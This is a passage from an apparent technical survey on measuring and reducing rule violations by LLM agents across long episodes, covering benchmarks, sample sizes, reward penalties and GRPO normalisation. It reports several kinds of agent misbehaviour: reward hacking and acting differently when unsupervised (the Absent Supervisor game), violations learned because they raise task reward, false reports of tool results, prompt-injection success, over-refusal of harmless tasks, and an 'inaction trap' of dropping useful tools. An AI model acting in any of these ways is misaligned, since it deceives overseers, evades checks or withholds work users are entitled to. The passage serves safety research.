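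This design also makes it hard to separate the effect of a turn's position from the effect of persuasion, because every turn adds another message pressing the agent to break the rule. An agent working alone on a code repository doesn't face that pressure, although failing tests and an approaching step limit might have a similar effect.

### Attack success and task length

*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports how the success of prompt injection varies with episode length. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time against an undefended agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Wen and colleagues split the results by number of tool calls and weighted each success rate by the share of tasks with that length. The weighted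 figure peaked at 9.2% for tasks with two calls, fell, and rose again at four. They take this to mean that attacks work best at intermediate lengths, where there is enough context to exploit but the workflow does not yet dilute the attack. Because of the weighting, though, the peak may just reflect how common two-call tasks are.

Another of their breakdowns gives actual success rates, in percent, according to when the injected text first reached the agent.

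| Tool calls in the episode | Injected at call 1 | Injected at call 2 | Injected at call 3 | Injected at call 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9 | 0.0 | – | – |
| 3 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 4 | 60.5 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 |

The first column fits the claim that chances accumulate. Injected text stays in the agent's context, so every later decision gives the attack another chance, and an early injection succeeds more often in a longer episode. Comparing attacks with exactly one call left tests whether position also matters. These attacks succeed 15.9% of the time in two-call episodes, 35.0% in three-call episodes and 5.9% in four-call episodes. If the hazard rose with position, these rates should increase with episode length, but they rise and then fall.

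These results don't show that position is harmless either, because episodes with different numbers of calls usually involve different tasks. Wen and colleagues use length as a stand-in for task complexity, so their results cannot separate the effects of length and complexity. Of the three studies, the GHOST experiment separates them best, since it keeps the task fixed and changes only the history and whether the user repeats the rule. ForesightSafety-SAGE also keeps the scenario fixed, but it adds pressure along with turns.

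The absolute rates in AgentSys are also dated. The same attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time against an undefended agent based on GPT-5.1, released about a year ago.

### Building late hazards into a benchmark

If late violations are rare in ordinary episodes, researchers can construct episodes that contain them. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, generated 1,000 synthetic episodes with an average of nine turns. Some of them have a delayed trigger, built in two parts. In the setup, the agent acquires something that looks harmless, such as a permission or a tool result. In the later part, a request depends on what the agent acquired, and acting on it is unsafe. The unsafe version shows the agent going ahead, and a safe version with the same setup shows it refusing or checking first. The violation therefore depends on information from much earlier in the episode, which simply adding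 idle turns would not achieve. (Shen's training tasks, in which the user withdraws permission partway through, use a related idea.)

ATBench tests models that judge completed episodes, not the agents themselves, so it cannot provide a violation rate. Judges differ widely on its long-context episodes with delayed triggers, where GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict 96% of the time and Qwen3.5-4B only 6%. GPT-5.4's score is less impressive given that, across the whole benchmark, about 31% of the episodes it called unsafe were actually safe. Each episode has a single safe or unsafe label, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a judge can find the violating step.

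Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) test whether violations come late in an episode in *HINTBench*. Their 596 episodes average 24 steps and contain 978 steps marked as risky. Most are synthetic. A model wrote a safe episode, a pipeline rewrote it to introduce errors at one to three points, and all three annotators had to approve the result. Another 60 reconstruct patterns from safety audits of office agents. The risky steps include unauthorised actions and skipped confirmations, but also false statements about what a tool returned.

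The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of risky steps a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. A flag counts as correct if it is within three steps of the marked step.

| Task | Best model in the main comparison | Human evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the episode is unsafe | 80.3 | 91.0 |
| Find the risky steps | 59.4 | 89.6 |
| Find them and name one of 12 error types | 36.7 | 73.2 |

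The first row averages the F1 scores for safe and unsafe episodes. The best model scored 30 points below the human evaluators at finding the steps, even with a tolerance of three steps either way, which is generous in a 24-step episode. The comparison included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and current models may do better.

Neither benchmark can show when violations occur naturally, because the generation process determined their positions. But HINTBench does reveal a difficulty in measuring this on real episodes. Wang and colleagues cut each synthetic unsafe episode off just after its first risky action and mixed the results with shortened safe episodes. The best detection score fell from 80.3 to 64.4. The two test sets contain different proportions of unsafe episodes, so not all of the drop is due to the cut, but a violation is probably easier to recognise once its consequences have appeared.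 If so, an automated judge would miss more violations near the end of episodes than near the start, because a violation at step 58 of 60 leaves little time for consequences to appear. The measured hazard would then be too low at late steps. Judges that score steps during training could make the same mistake.

### How many episodes it takes

Measuring the rate of rare violations takes many episodes, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a developer runs 300 episodes and finds no violations. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test only rules out rates above roughly 1%. At a 1% rate, an agent that runs 100,000 episodes a day would commit violations in about 1,000 of them.

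Comparing two training methods takes many more episodes. For violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number needed for each method is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell a violation rate of 0.5% from one of 0.25%, a developer needs roughly 9,400 episodes per method, about as many as Cui and colleagues used for their entire training run on software issues. A method that halves the violation rate could easily show no significant effect in a test with 500 episodes.

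Showing that the hazard rises with position is a separate problem that depends on the number of violations observed. If the hazard in the second half of an episode were twice that in the first, about two thirds of first violations would fall in the second half, compared with about half if the hazard were constant. Detecting this difference with the same confidence and power takes around 70 violations. Observing that many would require about 1,200 episodes of 60 steps at the 5.8% rate from the example above, or 70,000 episodes if only one in 1,000 contained a violation.

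These figures assume that every episode is independent, which is rarely true, because developers usually run the same tasks several times. In the GHOST experiment, for example, the 515 pairs of runs for GPT-5.5 came from only 103 tasks, and the published confidence interval is about as wide as one from 140 independent pairs. Adding new tasks therefore improves precision more than repeating old ones.

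*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching for rare violations instead of waiting for them to occur. Its program, BOA, explores the tree of possible agent outputs and environment responses, giving priority to branches that look unsafe and dropping those that are too improbable. In tests on four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, BOA found violations that ordinary evaluation missed.

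BOA can supply examples of violations, but it is less suited to measuring how often they happen, because its search favours unsafe paths and its safety score in the experiments is the share of explored paths that a judge rates as safe. Late violations are probably also the hardest for it to find, because the number of possible paths multiplies with every step and each prompt gets only ten minutes of computing time.

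## What one safety score for the whole episode achieves

An agent may keep deleting backup directories even if training gives every step its full weight, because the deletion raises the reward or leaves it unchanged. In that case, better averaging and less noise would not help. A developer can help distinguish this problem from dilution by subtracting one penalty from the score of the whole episode. The penalty should remove most of the violations if the reward is the main obstacle, but do little if dilution is, because all the steps share the penalty.

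### Rewards that favour the violation

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained language models on text versions of simple grid games from safety research. In one game, Absent Supervisor, the short path to the goal crosses a hazardous tile. The agent loses points for crossing it only when a supervisor is present, but a hidden score that training never uses deducts the points every time. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, settled on the short path. The 14-billion-parameter model earned a reward of about 40 but a hidden score of about 25.

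Çağatan and Zhao then tried GiGPO, a method that also compares actions taken from the same state, so that different steps of an episode can get different advantages. The results hardly changed. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to too little exploration, since the models find the short path immediately and never try the safe one. That can't be the whole explanation in Absent Supervisor, because the safe path gets less reward whenever the supervisor is absent. Exploration is a better explanation for another of their games, where agents walk into water because drowning early loses fewer points than wandering about, and most never reach the goal that would score more. In both games, dividing the reward more precisely among the steps doesn't help, because the training attempts contain no safer behaviour that scores better.

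These games show that a bad reward is enough to produce persistent violations. To find out whether a better reward is enough to remove them, someone has to change the reward and nothing else. Shen did this with the tasks described earlier, in which breaking the rules earns more than following them. The penalised reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda V$$

where $V$ is 1 if the episode contains any violation and 0 otherwise. Let $R_v$ be the highest task reward that any violating episode can earn, and $R_c$ the highest that any compliant episode can earn. The best compliant episode beats every violating one exactly when

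$$\lambda > R_v - R_c$$

Shen used $\lambda = 1$. In two worked examples from the paper, a violating episode beat the compliant limit by only about 0.04 and 0.05, so the penalty was far larger than the margin it had to cancel.

The condition does not include the number of steps, but a longer episode can widen the gap. Suppose every unauthorised call adds 0.03 to the reward, and the penalty is 1 however many calls the agent makes. The reward from one call is less than the penalty, but 40 calls add 1.2, which exceeds it. Shen avoids this by using task rewards with a fixed maximum. Imperfect monitoring also weakens the penalty. If a monitor catches only a fraction $d$ of violations, the average penalty is $d\lambda$, which must exceed the gap. If automated judges miss more violations near the end of an episode, as the HINTBench results suggest, the same nominal penalty deters late violations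 less.

### Results with a single penalty

Shen trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO, one on the task reward alone and one with the penalty as well. Training used no demonstrations of compliant behaviour. The table compares both copies with the untrained model on tasks where the agent can run jobs locally or call an external service. The instructions in the restricted version cap the number of calls, and the authorised version is identical except for a higher cap. Each figure comes from 48 attempts at 24 tasks, and "useful work" is scored from 0 to 1.

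| Measure | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation, restricted | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violation, restricted | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Safe completion, restricted | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Useful work, restricted | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Useful work, authorised | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

A profitable violation is one that earned more than any compliant episode could. The 8.3% rate comes from 4 violations in 48 attempts, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 20%, even if the attempts were independent. The difference from 75.0% is still much too large to be due to chance.

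A larger test on 24 new tasks varied the cap and the wording of the rule. The untrained model committed profitable violations in 10 of 288 restricted attempts, the model trained on task reward in 135 and the penalised model in 1. When the instructions allowed more calls, the penalised model used the extra allowance in 94 of 96 attempts, as often as the model trained without a penalty, so it had not simply learned to avoid the service.

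In these tasks, a penalty shared by all steps is strong enough to reverse what the agent learns from the task reward. This is good evidence that the task reward was the main cause of the violations.

The rate of violations that were rare before training also depended on the reward. On the task where the agent reports on its own repairs, the untrained model broke the rules in 1 of 48 attempts. After training on the task reward alone, it broke them in all 48. A separate copy trained with the penalty broke them in none. However, the penalty did not preserve all of the untrained model's ability. Under wider authorisation, repairs by the model trained with the penalty scored 0.813 on average, compared with 0.926 before training and 0.208 after training on the task reward alone.

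An agent can learn to commit violations even when most of its training tasks are harmless, because nothing in the reward for the harmless tasks discourages violations. When only a quarter of the training tasks offered a profitable violation, the agent at first learned it more slowly. After the same amount of training, 18.8% of restricted attempts contained a profitable violation, compared with 81.3% when every task offered one. With continued training, the rate rose to the 97.9% mentioned earlier, although only about 512 of the 2,048 training attempts were at tasks with a conflict.

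### Repair and transfer

The penalty works much less well once the agent has learned to break the rules. Shen took a model already trained on the task reward and continued training it either with the penalty or on the task reward alone. On the external-service task, 34 of 48 restricted attempts still contained a violation with the penalty, compared with 44 of 48 without it. On two other resource tasks, the counts were 31 and 35 with the penalty, compared with 43 and 46 without it.

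GRPO's group baseline may be part of the reason. If all eight attempts in a group break a rule, each loses 1 point, the group average also falls by 1, and the penalty disappears from every advantage. At a violation rate of 90%, this happens in about 43% of groups. The penalty also has no effect in groups without violations, which are most common when violations are rare. At the untrained model's violation rate of 27.1%, about 92% of groups contain both compliant and violating attempts, so the agent can learn something about the rule from almost every group. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a violation, only 0.8% of groups contain both. Shen's success with frequent violations therefore doesn't show how much training it would take to prevent rare ones. Oversampling hazardous tasks is one possible remedy.

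The penalty also improved behaviour on tasks that the agent had not trained on. In one set, the agent prepares work for release, but the owner changes the validation rule after the work has passed, and a later review changes the terms of approval. The work is still correct, so an agent that ignores the changes can publish it and receive full marks for it. Shen tested the models trained on resource limits, with 64 attempts at each of two kinds of release task.

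| Safe completion | Untrained | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence rules change midway | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| Evidence rules and vendor permissions both change | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |

The model trained with the penalty scored 89.1%, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. Part of that gap exists because training on the task reward made the model worse. Compared with the untrained model, the penalty added about 22 percentage points. When permissions also changed, the gain was smaller, and 28 of the 64 attempts still broke a rule.

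Transfer in another direction was weaker. A model trained with the penalty on repair reports had fewer profitable violations on new resource-allocation tasks than one trained without it (27.4% against 45.2%). But it broke some rule in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the untrained model did.

These results apply only partly to a violation at step 52, because they cover violations that depend on earlier events but not violations surrounded by 60 or 100 other steps. Shen doesn't report the number of steps per episode or the position of the violations, but the tasks look fairly short, probably between five and a few dozen tool calls. In one external-service example, the agent runs four jobs through the service, which uses up its nine authorised requests, and then runs a fifth job locally. The release tasks have 6, 8 or 10 batches of work, followed by reports, approvals and publication. Violations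 tend to come late in these episodes, because an agent has to use up its allowance before it can exceed it, and publication comes at the end.

### Scores with more than two values

A yes-or-no penalty is the same for an agent that refuses after one bad action and an agent that carries out the whole harmful task. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called MOSAIC that separates these cases by comparing episodes. The agent plans, can write out a safety check, and then either calls a tool to continue the task or refuses through a tool call that ends the episode. It makes four attempts at each task, and GPT-4o compares them in pairs. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so its score runs from 0 to 3. The full reward also includes points for correct formatting and a deduction for long outputs.

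Suppose a user asks for something harmful. In the first attempt, the agent refuses immediately. In the second, it opens a sensitive file and then refuses. In the third, it carries out most of the request before aborting, and in the fourth, it completes the request. If the judge ranks the attempts in that order, their advantages, leaving out formatting and length, are as follows.

| Attempt | Pairwise score | Advantage | Yes-or-no score | Advantage |
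|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses immediately | 3 | +1.34 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Opens the file, then refuses | 2 | +0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Aborts late | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Completes the request | 0 | −1.34 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the yes-or-no score, aborting late is no better than completing the request. The pairwise score gives the agent a reason to stop even after a bad start. But because pairwise scores are relative, they can also reward unsafe attempts. The attempt that opened the sensitive file gets a positive advantage here, and if all four attempts had caused harm, the least harmful would have received an advantage of +1.34.

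The effect of training depended on the model. In the table, the harm score comes from AgentHarm, a benchmark of explicitly malicious requests. The other two columns come from Agent Security Bench, which tests prompt injection. "Direct" injection puts the attacker's text in the user's message.

| Model | Harm score (0 to 1) | Direct injections that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
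| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.09 → 0.08 | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |

Training made Phi-4 somewhat less safe. Before training, it refused 43% of the harmless tasks on AgentHarm. The judge's instructions penalise such refusals, so training moved it towards helpfulness.

To test the reward itself, Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that labels each attempt separately as appropriate or inappropriate. Compared with training on pairwise comparisons, the harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.14, refusals of harmful tasks fell from 87% to 79%, and the success rate of direct injections rose from 42% to 51%. They conclude that agents need pairwise comparisons to learn safe timing. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing attempts, because the pairwise score also has seven possible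 values while the label has two. A judge that grades each attempt from 0 to 3 might do just as well. Pairwise judging is also noisy. In one training run, the judge chose the attempt shown first in about 60% of comparisons, although random ordering keeps this from favouring any behaviour on average.

*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) is closer to that graded alternative. It scores each episode on four dimensions: whether the agent used the right tools, whether it passed them safe inputs, whether its final response was safe, and whether it was helpful. Each dimension consists of yes-or-no criteria written for the task, such as whether the agent called a required tool, and a program checks nearly all of them. The training code converts each dimension's score to a scale from −1 to 1 and uses the weighted average as the episode's reward for GRPO.

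They compared this with two coarser rewards. One applies a fixed rule, such as rewarding the agent for refusing a harmful task without calling any tools. The other uses a separate safety model's verdict. The figures are average failure rates, in percent, across four safety benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Fixed rule | Safety model's verdict | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 15.9 |
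| Qwen3-14B | 54.8 | 26.4 | 27.7 | 24.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1 | training failed | training failed | 28.2 |

Most of the improvement on the Qwen models came from having any safety reward. The fixed rule alone achieved about three quarters of RUBAS's reduction on the 8-billion-parameter model and nearly all of it on the 14-billion-parameter one. The finer scores mattered more for GLM-4.7-Flash, which stopped making usable tool calls under both coarse rewards. This may be because coarse rewards often give every attempt in a group the same score, which gives GRPO no training signal.

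Loye and colleagues also removed each of the four dimensions in turn. With all four, the safety score (100 minus the average failure rate) was 84.1. Removing response safety lowered it to 72.1, and removing tool-use safety lowered it to 78.4. Removing the score for safe inputs raised the safety score to 90.3 but lowered accuracy on ordinary tool calls by 3.8 points. Removing the helpfulness score lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and raised safety slightly.

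A weighted average also lets good marks on one dimension offset bad marks on another. With equal weights, an episode that fails completely on tool use but is perfect otherwise scores 0.5, the same as a perfectly safe episode that is no help at all. Shen's condition applies here too, so the weight on safety has to exceed what the agent gains by ignoring safety. RUBAS allows different weights for different kinds of task and adds a penalty when the agent breaks certain strict criteria.

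### Finding the bad episode and finding the bad step

An episode-level penalty identifies a bad episode but not the step that made it bad. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) comes close to measuring how much this missing information matters. It uses a gate, a program, derived from a written policy, that checks every tool call and can block forbidden ones. Yu ran Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo tasks under prompt injection without blocking any calls, then used the gate to mark the ones it would have refused.

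The training method was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of stored attempts and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. In each pair, the preferred attempt completed the task without a violation, while the rejected one contained a forbidden call, and Yu cut it off just after the step with that call. Training on 113 pairs reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5%.

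Yu then changed how the rejected attempts were chosen, with the following results on held-out tasks.

| Rejected attempts | Share of them with a violation | Episodes with a violation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts without a violation | 0% | 31.9% |
| Attempts in which the attack succeeded | 54% | 22.0% |
| Any failed attempts | 55% | 20.2% |
| Attempts with a call the gate forbids | 100% | 10.3% |

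The trained agent committed fewer violations when the rejected attempts contained more of them. DPO on just 28 pairs selected by the gate reduced violations from 29.5% to 17.3%.

To separate the effect of choosing the episode from that of locating the step, Yu kept the attempts that the gate had selected but cut them at a random step. On the 230 test cases that every model completed without a technical error, 32.6% of episodes contained a violation when the rejected attempts used in training contained none. The rate was 13.0% when training used the gate's attempts cut at a random step, and 6.1% when they were cut at the forbidden call. Knowing which episode was bad therefore accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The gain from locating the step is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0 to 17.3 points and each method was trained only once.

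The random cut also differs somewhat from an episode-level score because it can fall before the forbidden call, leaving nothing wrong in the rejected attempt. Training on the whole uncut episode might therefore have done better than 13.0%. But AgentDojo episodes are short. Those that Wen and colleagues broke down by length had two to four tool calls, so a random guess at the bad step is often right. Locating the step probably helps more in a 60-step episode.

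### Safety gained by doing less

An agent can satisfy a safety score by not using the tools that lead to violations, and Yu's agent partly did this. Its permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 per 100 held-out episodes before training to 2.2 afterwards. It stopped creating calendar events on travel tasks, and its success rate on the travel tasks that require a change to the data fell from 64.3% to zero. When Yu trained on τ²-bench, a benchmark of airline customer service, the agent made no changes to any booking in 60 conversations, and so committed no violations. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, because some of them require no change.

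This is the inaction trap, and an average success rate can hide it. On AgentDojo as a whole, success rose from 35.5% to 39.9% despite the collapse on travel tasks. Yu argues that the training data must show each sensitive tool in both permitted and forbidden uses, since otherwise the agent can't tell whether the tool or the situation was wrong. Such examples are necessary but not sufficient. The stored attempts included 25 legitimate uses of the calendar tool, and the agent abandoned it anyway. The gate also made mistakes. In 26 of the 71 successful attempts it marked as violations, the refused action was exactly what the user had asked for.

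Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found a similar trade-off when safety and helpfulness were each scored from 0 to 3. Plaut used DPO on pairs of whole episodes to train four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The episodes came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication without saying how much. One model guessed the dose and changed the record before safety training, but asked the user afterwards. However, a flat refusal also usually gets the top safety score, and across all the training runs, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on the average of the two scores moved models along the same trade-off line, even though the training data included episodes that scored well on both. This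 is weak evidence about combined scores because that dataset was much smaller than the others.

Plaut's main question was whether safety training survives later training for helpfulness. The measure of persistence is

$$\frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

where each $S$ is the safety score of a model after the training named. It would be 0 if helpfulness training wiped out the safety gains and 1 if it left them intact. The average was 0.84, with individual models between 0.64 and 1.05. In the opposite order, almost nothing of the helpfulness training survived. Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

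Different rewards may explain why this result appears to conflict with Shen's finding that task training tripled the violation rate. Plaut removed every reference to safety from the helpfulness score, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data ($R^2 = 0.01$), so the second round of training gave unsafe episodes little advantage. In Shen's tasks, violations increase the reward. If so, the effects of safety training should survive later training on a neutral reward but weaken under one that favours violations. Neither study tested this directly, since Shen did not continue training a penalised model on the task reward.

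### Early and late within an episode

The deletion at step 52 happens in a legitimate task, so the agent should skip that step and carry out the other 59, rather than refuse at once as it should with a harmful request. A single score can teach this kind of restraint, at least in short episodes. In one of Shen's release tasks, the owner changes a validation rule and replaces the approval after the agent has finished the main work. The model trained on the task reward published with the old approval. The penalised model renewed its report and obtained the new approval before publishing. It had learned to insert specific steps near the end of a workflow, although no training signal was tied to a particular step.

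It is less clear that these methods teach agents to stop earlier. Agarwal and colleagues designed their comparisons to favour early refusal, but they report only how often agents refuse, not when. Their tests could show little change in timing because the malicious text appears either in the user's message or in the first tool result. Training episodes had at most 20 turns in MOSAIC and 4 in RUBAS.

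A yes-or-no penalty also does nothing to discourage further violations after the first. Suppose the agent has deleted the backup directory at step 52. It could stop and tell the user, or it could delete a second directory to free more space. The penalty is the same either way, so if the second deletion helps the task, the reward favours it. After an early minor breach in a long episode, the agent would face no further penalty for the rest of the task. Pairwise comparison can avoid this if the judge ranks the episode with one deletion above the episode with two. Yu also defines a reward that subtracts a fixed amount for every forbidden call, so the second deletion would lower the reward as much as the first, but the training pairs use only whether an episode contains any forbidden call.

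## Normalising the safety penalty separately from the task reward

Shen's penalty of 1 was far larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rules. A developer who worries about the inaction trap might choose a smaller penalty, and GRPO's group normalisation can then almost hide it. Suppose the monitor in the running example subtracts 0.2 from the attempt that deleted the backup directory. The eight scores are then 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.475 and a standard deviation of about 0.479, and the deleting attempt's advantage is

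$$\frac{0.8 - 0.475}{0.479} \approx +0.68$$

The three clean successes get an advantage of about +1.10. The update still makes the deletion command more probable, though less so than without the penalty. With a penalty of $p$, the attempt containing the deletion scores $1-p$ and the group mean is $(4-p)/8$, so that attempt's advantage is negative only when $p$ exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

Over many groups, training still discourages a deletion that has no effect on success, because the alternatives at step 52 earn 0.2 more on average. But updates from the few episodes that contain the deletion make it more likely, and the correction comes from episodes in which the agent reached a similar point and did something else.

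The same penalty can also be far too strong. If all eight attempts pass the tests and one deletes the directory, the scores are seven 1s and one 0.8, and the deleting attempt's advantage is −2.65. A penalty of 0.01 would also give −2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the penalty.

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on multi-step household tasks in a text simulation, adding a small reward for predicting the next observation. In groups where every attempt failed, little else varied, so normalisation stretched the small term to full size. The agents learned to predict well and stopped doing the tasks. Success fell to 1% or less with coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 on the added term. Training without dividing by the standard deviation avoided the collapse. The same algebra applies to any small term in a combined score, including a small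 safety penalty.

### Two scores instead of one

The alternative is to normalise the task reward $R$ and the violation indicator $V$ separately within the group, and only then combine them:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)} - \lambda\, \frac{V_i - \mathrm{mean}(V)}{\mathrm{std}(V)}$$

In the example, one attempt in eight has $V = 1$, so $V$ has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.331. The violation term for the deleting attempt is therefore $-\sqrt{7}\,\lambda$, or about $-2.65\lambda$. Its task term is +1, so any weight $\lambda$ above 0.38 makes its total negative. In general, the violation term for a lone violator in a group of $G$ attempts is $-\sqrt{G-1}\,\lambda$.

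The table compares the two methods when the deleting attempt passes the tests.

| The other seven attempts | One combined score, penalty 0.2 | Two scores, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 pass, 4 fail | +0.68 | −0.06 |
| All pass | −2.65 | −1.06 |
| All fail | +2.65 | +1.59 |

With two separately normalised scores, the violation always subtracts 1.06 from the advantage, whereas with one combined score its effect depends on how much the task reward varies. The last row shows that separate normalisation doesn't guarantee a negative advantage. If a task is so hard that only the deleting attempt succeeds, the penalty's weight would have to exceed 1 to make that attempt's advantage negative.

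Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how much each term influences a combined score. If the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between a term and the advantage is the term's standard deviation divided by that of the total. A penalty for rare violations therefore has little influence. If one attempt in 1,000 contains a violation and the penalty is 1, the penalty's standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with 0.5 for the reward on a task that the agent passes half the time, so the penalty's correlation with the advantage is only about 0.06.

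In their translation experiments, the neglected term was accuracy. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. Training on a combined score raised readability but lowered accuracy, and the model sometimes answered in simple English. A judge model chose its translations over the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% after training with separate normalisation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion on tool calling in *GDPO*. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model learned both correct calls and the required format better with separate normalisation.

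Normalisation discards the scale of the penalty, which is a drawback for safety. If only one attempt in a group of eight commits a violation, it gets $-2.65\lambda$ whether it deleted a scratch file or a production database. Grading violations by severity only partly helps. If one attempt has a penalty of 1, another has a penalty of 10 and six are clean, the average penalty is 1.375, and the attempt with the minor violation gets a bonus of $0.11\lambda$ because its penalty is below average. A separate term for each kind of violation, with its own weight, would avoid this.

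The size of the deduction also depends on how common the violation is within the group. If two of eight attempts break the rule, each loses $1.73\lambda$, but if seven do, each loses only $0.38\lambda$. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the same kind of scaling for failed attempts added to a group of successes, and warns that a larger advantage does not necessarily improve performance. As with a combined score, a group gives no safety signal if none or all of its attempts break the rule.

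*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents to act as caregivers over many turns, avoids some of the problems of normalising the safety penalty by leaving it unnormalised. Every turn of an episode with a violation gets a fixed negative advantage in place of the episode's performance score. The penalty therefore remains even when every attempt in the group breaks the rule, and good work on later turns cannot offset it.

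### Setting a target rate

The weight $\lambda$ still has to come from somewhere. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer specify how often violations may happen and adjusts the weight during training. The problem becomes

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_V(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_R$ is the average task reward, $J_V$ the average violation cost and $d$ the limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use a yes-or-no cost for each episode, so $d$ is simply a target violation rate. The weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier, follows the gap between the observed rate $\bar V$ and the target:

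$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\bar V - d)\bigr)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. $\lambda$ rises while the agent misses the target and falls once the agent meets it, which gives the task reward more influence again. (Girgis and colleagues also rescale the reward and constraint weights so that together they sum to 1.) The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. The basic rule tends to overshoot and oscillate, and some variants dampen this by also using the current gap and its rate of change to set $\lambda$.

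Adjusting the multiplier only helps if training responds to it as intended. Girgis and colleagues prove that this fails when the code combines the rewards before normalising them. Let $\sigma_R$, $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_S$ be the group's standard deviations of the reward, the violation indicator and the combined score. The combined advantage is then equal to a weighted sum of the two separately normalised terms, with weights

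$$\frac{\lambda_R\, \sigma_R}{\sigma_S} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\lambda\, \sigma_V}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\lambda_R$ is the weight on the reward. In the running example, a penalty of 0.2 works out to an effective weight of 0.14. Because $\sigma_S$ depends on every multiplier, raising one of them changes the influence of all the terms. If the penalty rises from 0.2 to 10, the gap in advantage between a clean success and a clean failure shrinks from 2.09 to 0.32, so the agent learns little about the task from that group.

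With separate normalisation, the multipliers are the effective weights. The method still rescales each term within its group, so it does not solve the original constrained problem exactly, as Girgis and colleagues acknowledge.

### Gridworld, driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two methods in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava or running its battery low. The target rate for both violations was 1%. With separate normalisation, the rates settled near the target, and learning was more stable across five runs. With a combined score, both rates dropped almost to zero early on and the agent learned the task less well. The combined penalty was therefore too strong here, unlike in the example, where it was swamped. This may be because the goal reward is sparse, and in groups where every attempt fails, normalisation scales up even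 a tiny penalty to full size. A developer who cares only about avoiding lava would prefer the combined score here.

In the driving experiment, a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model planned four seconds of driving at a time. The constraints required it to cause no collision, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of cases. The overall score in the table covers these three rules, progress and comfort, and is zero for any plan that breaks one of the rules. PPO-Lagrangian is an older constrained method that trains a critic.

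| Training | Stays on drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Overall score | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 78.9% | 95.3% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 80.0% | 89.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined | 88.7% | 95.5% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
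| PPO-Lagrangian | 89.1% | 98.6% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

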